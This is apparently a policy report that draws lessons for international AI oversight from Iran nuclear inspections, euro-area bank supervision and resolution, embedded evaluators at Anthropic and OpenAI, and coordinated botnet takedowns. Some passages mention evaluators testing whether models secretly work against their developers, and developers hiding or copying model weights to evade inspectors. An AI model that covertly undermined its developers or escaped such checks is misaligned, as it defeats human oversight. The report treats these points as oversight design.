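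Owen Alterman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also warned that the IAEA might never ask for access, that Iran could drag out the process, and that the other powers might avoid an inspection that could end the deal. As far as is publicly known, no access request ever went to a vote, so the 24-day limit remains untested.

Critics also said that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days, and they were right about small items such as computers or papers. Traces of uranium are harder to remove, and inspectors can detect microscopic particles years later by wiping surfaces with cloths. The IAEA found uranium this way at several undeclared places in Iran, including a warehouse that Iran had emptied before inspectors arrived.

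### A penalty that no veto could block

The last rows of the table describe snapback, the rule under which the old sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It works in four steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
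3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, six earlier resolutions against Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

New UN Security Council sanctions normally require nine votes and no veto. Once snapback was triggered, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council passed a resolution to continue sanctions relief, which also required nine votes and no veto. Russia could vote for that resolution to protect Iran, but it could not veto the return of sanctions. France could have restored the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, even if all 14 other members supported it.

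The text protects contracts that companies signed before the sanctions returned, as long as the contracts complied with the deal. It also records Iran's warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal. The arrangement was due to expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

### From the deal to the bombing

For its first three years, the Iran nuclear deal largely worked as intended. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage and kept its stock below 300 kilograms at low enrichment. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed this. Iran began breaking the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. In 2021 Iran withdrew some of the inspectors' additional rights, and in 2022 it removed many of their cameras.

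The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% purity, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's 35-member board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

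### Snapback on paper and in practice

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so would expire. On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief failed. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, which also failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still evening in New York. The United Nations' summary, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, therefore gives the date as 27 September, while Britain's ambassador gave it as the 28th in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* transcript.

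The procedure worked as designed, but Russia, China and Iran do not accept the outcome. They argue that the European states lost the right to trigger snapback by breaking their own commitments under the deal, and that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) summarises the European reply that a valid notification restored the earlier resolutions and that only the paragraphs on sanctions relief have lapsed.

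The European reading fits the text better, because under its own terms Resolution 2231 does not expire if the old sanctions have come back. But the text doesn't specify whether a state that breaks its own commitments can still trigger snapback. A similar question arose in the Council in 2020, when the United States tried to use the mechanism two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other members, including Britain and France, replied that it was no longer a participant.

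The restored sanctions also needed a committee to administer them and a panel of experts to report violations, both of which required further decisions. Russia and China opposed the appointment of a chair for the committee. The National (2026) reported that by August 2026 the dispute had held up the leadership of all the Council's committees for almost eight months, and that ten elected members and five incoming ones called this the longest delay in the Council's history. Russia and China also rejected eight experts whom UN officials had proposed. On 17 September they vetoed a US proposal to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although 11 members voted for it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

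Britain's ambassador said after the vote that the sanctions remain binding on every UN member. That is correct on the European reading, but two of Iran's most important partners treat them as void, and no UN panel is monitoring compliance. In September 2025 the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether the Western states could recreate the panel of experts, and by that standard it has failed so far.

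### Inspections in late 2026

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board in November 2025 that Iran had let inspectors return to many undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors have had no access to the bombed enrichment plants since the strikes. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A US-Iranian memorandum in June raised hopes, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi said inspections would go ahead, but Iran still kept inspectors away from the bombed plants.

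On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall" report a breach, but the referral came almost 15 months after the board found Iran in breach in June 2025. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times that the board put it off. Russia and China could not block the referral because no member of the board has a veto, but they can veto any action in the Council. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers a similar response unlikely this time.

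The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It proposed gradual steps towards a return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In the previous quarter, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevents access.

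Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says safe access is "materially impossible" because of the strikes. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA cannot demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn attacks on them (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections* (2026)). The complaint has some force, since a state whose inspected plants were bombed the day after a critical vote will doubt that inspections make it safer. But danger at the sites cannot fully explain why Iran is withholding access, because President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran seems to be keeping access to bargain with. Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake* reported in early December that talks with Washington had been deadlocked for months.

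### The case for inspections

Defenders of inspections can argue that they can work even when a government strongly resists, citing the results in both countries while access lasted. In Iraq, the inspectors destroyed far more chemical weapons than the bombing of 1991 had, and Saddam never rebuilt his stockpiles. In Iran, the uranium stock stayed small for as long as the deal held, and the IAEA knew where it was.

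Inspections were only part of what constrained Iraq and Iran. Sanctions deprived Iraq's programmes of money and parts, and inspectors in Iran were checking limits that its government had accepted for other reasons. Still, inspections compare well with bombing. The strikes of June 2025 wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can now say how much of its uranium enriched to 60% survived. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms are at one site, but it can't inspect that site.

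### Access to AI developers

The resolutions and agreements concern weapons, so applying their lessons to AI is inference. The most useful feature to copy is a standing right of access. A treaty could give a shared oversight body's examiners permanent workspace at every declared data centre above a compute threshold, as the IAEA had at Natanz. The body should also be able to choose undeclared sites to inspect, as UNSCOM could, because a state may leave the most important sites off its list.

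A deadline for settling disputes about access is worth copying too, but 24 days is far too long for software. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, somebody could copy a model made up of a trillion two-byte numbers to another site in under half an hour. A developer could delete the original and alter the records of the training run just as quickly, and inspectors may find no equivalent of uranium dust afterwards.

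It would be hard to empty a hall of 100,000 chips and hide its power lines in 24 days, so a delay of that length might be acceptable for finding out whether a building is a large data centre, but not for finding out what its chips have been computing. For that, the state should have to cut the site's outside connections and preserve its records within hours, and could argue about access afterwards. The Iran deal's access procedure did not require a suspected site to be left untouched during a dispute. Such a freeze would still miss a copy made earlier, and the oversight body would need technical means to check that the chips had stopped.

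A developer ordered to delete a model would also struggle, as Iraq did, to prove that it had complied. Iraq could at least have destroyed its missiles in front of inspectors, but a developer can delete a file in front of them and still have a copy elsewhere. An order to delete should therefore come with a measure that examiners can observe over time, such as control over which programs run on the chips.

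Automatic penalties could help in disputes between states that have a veto. The body's technical staff, or any member, would report a refusal, and penalties would start after a fixed number of hours or days unless a majority voted against them. To avoid the gaps in the Iran deal, the treaty should say whether a state that has left or broken the agreement may still trigger the penalties. It should also appoint and fund the people who monitor the penalties in advance, so that opponents can't use a second vote to undo the first. If examiners report a breach, the countdown to penalties should start at once, without a political board spending 15 months deciding whether to pass the report on.

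Even a perfectly drafted agreement wouldn't make a dominant state comply. Iran has a much smaller economy than the United States or China, yet neither sanctions nor two rounds of bombing have so far got inspectors back into its enrichment plants. Few governments would dare to impose serious sanctions on either AI power, and both could withstand considerable harm if they thought the technology was worth it. Each might be more afraid that breaking the agreement would free the other to resume training as well. The Iran deal had a similar rule, which let a state stop honouring its commitments if a serious breach remained unresolved. Between two AI rivals, though, resuming training in response would restart the race that the agreement was meant to slow, so the threat would work best if neither side had to carry it out. Against a smaller state that hosts a data centre, cutting off the supply of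 chips would be safer and probably more effective.

Spying would be an even greater worry than it was in Iraq. The governments that lent experts to UNSCOM already knew how to make nerve gas and had little to learn from Iraqi factories. An American examiner in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese examiner in San Francisco, could learn training methods that their own government wants. Examiners should therefore be the body's own employees and work on machines that stay on site. The body could accept tips about hidden data centres from any government but, like Blix, should give nothing back except its official findings.

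If the body paid inspectors itself, some suspicion would remain, because they would still have a nationality and perhaps a career to return to at home. Recruitment would also be harder, because the body would have to compete with developers' salaries. The body could use specialists on loan for work that doesn't expose a rival's secrets, such as designing tests or studying published models. If it sent them into laboratories to save money, one proven case of spying could lead every laboratory to refuse it access.

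## Supervising and closing banks in the euro area

Since 2014 the euro area has had a joint authority that supervises large banks in every member state, and since 2016 a second one that can close them overnight. Like AI developers, banks are private companies that operate across borders and keep their records confidential, and the failure of one can bring down others within days. Dario Amodei also cites banking as the precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Such evaluators were working at Anthropic and OpenAI by December 2026, but on terms those companies had agreed to voluntarily.

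Until 2014 each euro state supervised its own banks. National supervisors had reasons to be lenient with large domestic banks, and when those banks failed, the state usually paid. Ireland's rescues cost so much that the government needed emergency loans. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed to move supervision to the European Central Bank (ECB) in return for a promise that a common fund could put money directly into failing banks. States had guarded their supervisory power for decades, but they gave it up because they were in a crisis and wanted the money.

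### One team for each large bank

The ECB directly supervises banks that count as significant, for example because they have more than €30 billion in assets. The ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* put their number at 111 in March 2023, with almost 82% of banking assets in the participating countries. The number of significant banks has stayed close to that since. National authorities supervise the rest, though the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them.

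*Article 3 Joint supervisory teams* (2014), part of the ECB's rules, requires each significant bank to have its own joint supervisory team. The team's members come from the ECB and from the national supervisors of the countries where the bank has its headquarters, subsidiaries or large branches. According to the ECB, an ECB official leads the team for three to five years and generally comes from outside the bank's home country. Sub-coordinators from the national authorities each take charge of a subject or a region. The team for a Spanish bank with a Portuguese subsidiary might have a German leader in Frankfurt and sub-coordinators in Madrid and Lisbon.

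The Joint Supervisory Team assesses the bank's risks every year and draws up a programme of examinations (Croatian National Bank, *What is the role of Joint Supervisory Teams?*, 2020). The ECB can demand documents, question staff and search the bank's offices, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. Separate teams carry out the longer on-site inspections.

The supervisory team proposes orders to a Supervisory Board, where every national supervisor has a seat. The proposals then go to the ECB's Governing Council. A decision takes effect unless the Council objects within ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The ECB can make a bank hold more capital, give up a line of business or remove a manager, and it can withdraw the bank's licence.

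As with UN troops, national authorities choose which staff to lend and continue to employ them. The ECB can ask an authority to change its choice, but the EU's auditors warned in 2016 that the ECB depended heavily on the staff national authorities sent. A reluctant national member can slow a team down but cannot block it, because the ECB has legal power over the bank itself and does not need the home state's consent.

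The EU has since used similar teams elsewhere, including for technology companies that banks depend on. In November 2025 its financial regulators named 19 such companies, among them the European cloud units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. European officials are therefore gaining some experience of examining the companies that host AI models, although their task is to check that banks' systems keep running.

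### The night of 6 June 2017

Banco Popular was Spain's sixth-largest bank and had never recovered from losses on its property loans. In the spring of 2017 it admitted errors in its accounts and looked for a buyer, while customers withdrew billions of euros. It became the first case for the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that decides what happens to a failing bank under ECB supervision. "Resolution" means reorganising or selling such a bank at its investors' expense, without the delay of an ordinary bankruptcy.

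| Time | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 3 June | Spain's resolution authority, FROB, receives instructions to find a buyer | Single Resolution Board |
| Sunday 4 June | Two larger banks, Santander and BBVA, sign confidentiality agreements | The possible buyers |
| Monday 5 June | Popular asks for an emergency loan in the morning and a bigger one in the afternoon; it receives part of the money before the lender says it can provide no more | Popular and the Bank of Spain |
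| Tuesday 6 June | Popular's board tells the ECB that the bank is likely to fail; the ECB consults the Resolution Board and declares it "failing or likely to fail" | Popular, then the ECB |
| Wednesday 7 June, soon after 03:00 | Santander offers one euro; BBVA does not bid | Santander |
| Soon after 05:00 | The Commission receives the resolution scheme | Single Resolution Board |
| 06:30 | The Commission endorses the scheme | European Commission |
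| Before branches open | FROB cancels the shares, converts or cancels the riskier bonds and transfers the bank | FROB |

Popular's branches opened as usual that morning. The European Commission (2017) announced that depositors had uninterrupted access to all their money, and FROB (2017) said the sale had no impact on public finances. About 300,000 shareholders lost their entire investment, as did the holders of the riskiest bonds. The next-riskiest bonds were converted into new shares, which Santander bought for one euro.

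The authorities could decide so quickly because they had already done most of the work. The Single Resolution Board had adopted a plan for Popular in December 2016, and on 23 May it hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank. On 3 June, its *Decision of the Executive Session of the Board* (2017) started the sale while Popular was still open. Popular had also collected documents that bidders could study during its own search for a buyer.

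Some of this preparation was for the wrong problem. The 2016 plan was to rebuild the bank with its investors' money and keep it independent, which would not have helped a bank that had run out of cash. Deloitte had less than two weeks to value the bank, and its estimates ranged from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. EU law allows a provisional valuation when time is short, and opening the bank on Wednesday without enough cash would have been worse than relying on a rough estimate. But the wide range helps explain why investors felt cheated.

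### Why the Commission had to sign

The Resolution Board had the experts and the plan, but it could not put the scheme into force alone because of a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies in Brussels run a system of levies on scrap metal, and an Italian steelmaker, Meroni, refused to pay. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the recipient would in effect be making economic policy.

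The Court relaxed this Meroni doctrine in 2014, when it let an EU agency ban certain financial trades in an emergency because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the ban. But closing a bank requires a good deal of judgement about whether resolution is in the public interest and who should bear the losses. EU lawmakers therefore gave the Commission 24 hours to endorse the Board's scheme or object to its discretionary parts. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council, made up of member states' ministers, to object on the ground that resolution is not in the public interest. In Popular's case, *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) gives the Commission's reasons in a few short paragraphs, which mostly state that the Commission agrees with the Board.

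FROB then had to carry out the scheme under Spanish law. If a national authority fails to do so, the Board can give orders directly to the bank.

Investors filed about a hundred cases in the EU courts. In 2022 the General Court dismissed the first five but accepted that investors could sue the Resolution Board over the scheme. The Commission appealed on that point and won in June 2024, when the Court of Justice held that the scheme had no binding legal effect until the Commission endorsed it, so investors had to challenge the Commission's decision. The Court had already ruled in 2021, in a case about a Latvian bank, that investors cannot separately challenge the ECB's finding that a bank is failing.

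The Commission therefore answers in court for closing a bank, although it had less than an hour and a half to examine the final scheme. This arrangement is easier to defend because Commission officials attend the Board's meetings as observers and had seen the case develop. It also gives people who have lost money a single institution to sue. But it would be a poor model if the signing institution had not followed the case from the start.

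### Two banks that Italy handled itself

On 23 June 2017, about two weeks after the Popular sale, the ECB declared that Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, two banks in north-eastern Italy, were failing or likely to fail. This time the Resolution Board decided that resolution was not in the public interest, because the banks' failure would not seriously threaten financial stability. They therefore fell under Italian insolvency law. That Sunday the government passed a decree to wind them up, and Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, took over the healthy parts for one euro. Italy paid almost €4.8 billion in cash and offered guarantees of up to €12 billion.

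The Commission approved this state aid because it accepted that the failures would hurt the regional economy. The Board and the Commission applied different legal tests, so their decisions did not strictly contradict each other, but the result was hard to defend. Europe had built the new system so that investors would pay for failed banks, and within weeks taxpayers were paying again. Once the Board had declined to act, the outcome depended on how much the national government was willing to spend.

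National courts can also refuse to close a bank that the ECB has found to be failing. In 2018 the ECB found the Latvian bank ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary failing, and the Resolution Board left both to be wound up under national law. A Luxembourg court then refused to liquidate the subsidiary because it did not meet the national test for insolvency.

### From closing a bank to halting an AI system

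This paragraph is an inference from the banking cases. A shared oversight body could keep a plan for halting each developer's models, as the Resolution Board keeps a plan for each large bank. The plan would list the running copies of each model, their hosts, the places where the developer stores the weights, and the customers, such as hospitals, who would need a replacement. Even if the plan was written for the wrong kind of halt, as Popular's was for the wrong kind of rescue, its lists would still save hours.

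The approval rule is also useful. If several governments insist on a say, they can have a fixed period to object before the order takes effect. In an AI emergency, the halt would have to come first and the objection period afterwards.

The Board's power to step in when a national authority does nothing would be much harder to copy. It works because EU law applies directly in Spain and Spanish courts enforce it. In the United States, by contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2006 that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were not law that US courts could enforce. So Congress would probably have to give a treaty body's halt orders legal force in advance.

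The decision was also easier with Popular than it would be with an AI developer. Popular's own board said the bank was likely to fail, and it had clearly run out of cash. A developer may believe that its model is safe, and no single measurement will show whether it is right. Popular also had a buyer, Santander, which could take over its accounts and run them safely, but a dangerous model would remain dangerous if another company took it over. The developer's customers could at best switch to a different model, as many of Anthropic's did in June 2026.

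### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Supervisors can use emergency powers well only if they already know the company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. Much of this work concerns alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend. He committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI that day.

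Agreeing on terms took longer. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had begun work at the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with four organisations.

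| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with office space, company laptops and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff; no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Limited to that task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
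| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and the monitoring of agents | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
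| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without published details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly the best of these. Only METR has the highest of the three levels of access described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and it may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. But the ban on seeing a model's architecture limits anyone trying to judge how its design affects its behaviour.

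OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that nobody has access to the company's internal chat, and that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

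Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, says that in OpenAI's view the job extends to only a portion of a single model's training, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). That could leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but thought the company was backing away from the pledge.

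The White House Accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, does not require evaluators to work inside a company. Early in 2026, though, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) but had no editorial control. None of the announced arrangements covers a Chinese developer.

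### Who pays and who can act on the findings

Anthropic directly pays one evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty does the work. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, the sort of tie that a group of evaluators wants to rule out. More than 200 researchers have signed those evaluators' open letter, which also asks for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

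METR's funding allows it more independence. Its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. Goodfire is an odd choice of auditor because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down.

No announced agreement lets an evaluator stop a training run, delay a release or switch off a system, and none describes a direct way for evaluators to contact a government. Evaluators can publish reports, which officials can read when the public does, but that would have been too slow to help Hugging Face. In banking, by contrast, a supervisory team's findings can lead to a bank losing its licence. Amodei's outline for legislation would give the government power to block training, but an evaluator who sees a danger at night would still need the right to call the official who holds that power.

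Employees need some protection too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he and Mikita Balesni believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an embedded evaluator will learn much less than the access terms suggest if staff avoid them.

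### Examiners who come to think like the company

Supervisors who work alongside the people they supervise can come to share their outlook, a problem economists call regulatory capture. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks they worked in, and one said he had seen capture begin within three weeks.

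Large numbers of examiners don't solve the problem either. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase, but none were stationed in the unit whose traders lost more than $6 billion that year. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people can still do useful work if they choose a few subjects well, but the public should not take their silence on everything else as approval.

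The best evidence that an examiner's employer matters comes from American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule kept banks from choosing the milder examiner, the gap probably reflects the examiners rather than the banks. This supports the ECB's practice of putting a foreigner in charge of each team.

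Banking has other ways to keep supervisors from getting too close to the banks they oversee. The ECB replaces team leaders every few years and uses separate inspection teams that have no long working relationship with a bank's managers. In the United States, senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation would be harder for AI because there might be no equally good team to replace the departing one.

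Fear of losing access may be a greater danger for AI evaluators than friendship with a developer's staff. METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stand by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. Bank examiners do not have this worry, because banks cannot refuse to admit them.

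Reuters' sources said that the measures under discussion included barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable, but their proposed ban would make evaluators worse at their job. Bank supervisors learn a great deal by comparing banks, and they notice a lax practice more easily when they have seen a stricter one elsewhere. A shared oversight body could keep separate teams at each developer and have a small central group compare their findings, with the technical secrets removed.

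Developers can pay for evaluators without controlling them. The ECB charges the banks it supervises more than €600 million a year in fees, but a bank cannot select its examiners, negotiate what they may see or stop paying because it dislikes a report. AI developers could pay a similar compulsory fee, so that evaluators would not fear losing a contract. Evaluators would also not fear losing access if they had a legal right of entry.

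## International police operations against botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Unlike a bank, it has no head office, managers or licence that an authority can withdraw. The machines may be in a hundred countries, and each police force has authority only over those on its own territory. Since 2021, groups of roughly seven to eleven countries have repeatedly disrupted such networks by acting on the same days, each under its own law and without an international body that could order them to take part. These operations are the closest equivalent in practice to halting an AI system that runs in many states at once, although several of the networks came back within months.

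### Taking over Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later rented it to other criminals. It reached victims through infected email attachments and then installed whatever software those criminals had paid for, often ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers were apparently infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

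The operators controlled the infected machines through several hundred servers around the world. If one country had seized only the servers on its territory, it would have warned the operators and left them the rest. Dutch police, quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), therefore thought all the countries had to act at the same time.

Police prepared for a long time before taking down the Emotet botnet. German investigators started in August 2018. According to Bertram's *Gefangen im Netz* (2022), the case began in her Frankfurt prosecutors' office. A tip led the German federal police, the BKA, to a server in Brazil with publicly readable logs, which led them to a machine in Germany. That machine was a dead end, but the BKA found better leads in the malware itself, and investigators monitored one server after another. British police worked with their partners for nearly two years to map the network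 and led the financial investigation, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that took part in the operation: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. Two EU agencies, Europol and Eurojust, coordinated them. Europol supports national police forces and Eurojust helps prosecutors work together, but neither can seize servers or arrest suspects. Eurojust held regular conferences where the countries agreed on a strategy. On the day of the operation, both agencies ran control centres, which some officers joined by video because of the pandemic.

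Each country still needed a legal basis of its own. Bertram and the US Justice Department describe several of them.

| Country | Part in the operation | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Seized 17 servers and set up a police server to receive the infected machines' traffic | A "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with technical measures and extended to servers found later, plus further seizure orders |
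| Netherlands | Placed a police file on two of the network's three main servers | A German request for legal assistance, and a new Dutch law that lets police hack |
| Ukraine | Searched the premises of a suspect and two witnesses | A German request for legal assistance |
| Lithuania | Seized servers | A German request for legal assistance |
| United States | Identified servers that spread the malware and warned the companies hosting them | A search warrant; the FBI left it to foreign police to replace the malware |

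The German prosecutors drafted each request with colleagues in the country that would receive it, so that each request was for something that country's law allowed.

The police kept the plan secret until they acted on 26 January 2021, according to the security company LIFARS (2021). BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reports that they took control of the network from one of its suspected operators in Ukraine. Infected computers then fetched the police file from the Dutch servers as if it were a normal Emotet update. The file cut their connection to the criminals and made them contact the police server instead. A Swiss tracking site listed 98 active Emotet control servers before the operation and 20 shortly after it, though the police may have been running some of those 20.

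The file also contained an instruction to uninstall Emotet at 1 pm on 25 April. The BKA led the removal, and Europol said it was not involved, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The three-month wait let the police gather evidence and gave internet providers time to warn affected customers. Removing Emotet did not remove any other malware it had installed. It is unclear how many computers the police reached. The BKA counted more than 50,000 systems that had contacted its server, while WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the remaining infections at roughly one million.

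Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on computers it already controlled. The police had taken nearly all of Emotet's network, but its core group was still free, probably in Russia, and could rebuild it. TrickBot could spread it again because it had survived attacks by Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command in autumn 2020. The takeover still spared many victims during the months Emotet was gone.

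### Operation Endgame

In May 2024 many of the same countries began Operation Endgame against several kinds of malware at once. Some of the first suspects had helped run Emotet, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024). The operation has continued in rounds. The 2025 figures below come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. The 2026 figures come from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) and Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*.

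| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot, Trickbot and others | Over 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 | 20 | 1 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | None announced |
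| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None announced |

The counts of servers and domains are rough. For May 2024, German authorities reported 1,300 domains, not 2,000, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*. The counts are also a poor measure of success, because criminals can rent a new server in minutes. How long the malware stays offline matters more, and those results are mixed. Bumblebee and Trickbot were targets in both 2024 and 2025. DanaBot resurfaced after the May 2025 round, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. In June 2026, police and Microsoft disrupted about 200 servers that controlled StealC and Amadey. Less than five months later, police took down 102 servers for StealC alone.

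Few arrests have followed because many suspects live in countries such as Russia that won't help arrest them, as Schaffer pointed out after the Emotet operation. In 2025 German authorities put 18 suspects on the EU's most-wanted list. The coalition also asks visitors to its website, in Russian, who they think is hiding the biggest secret this season.

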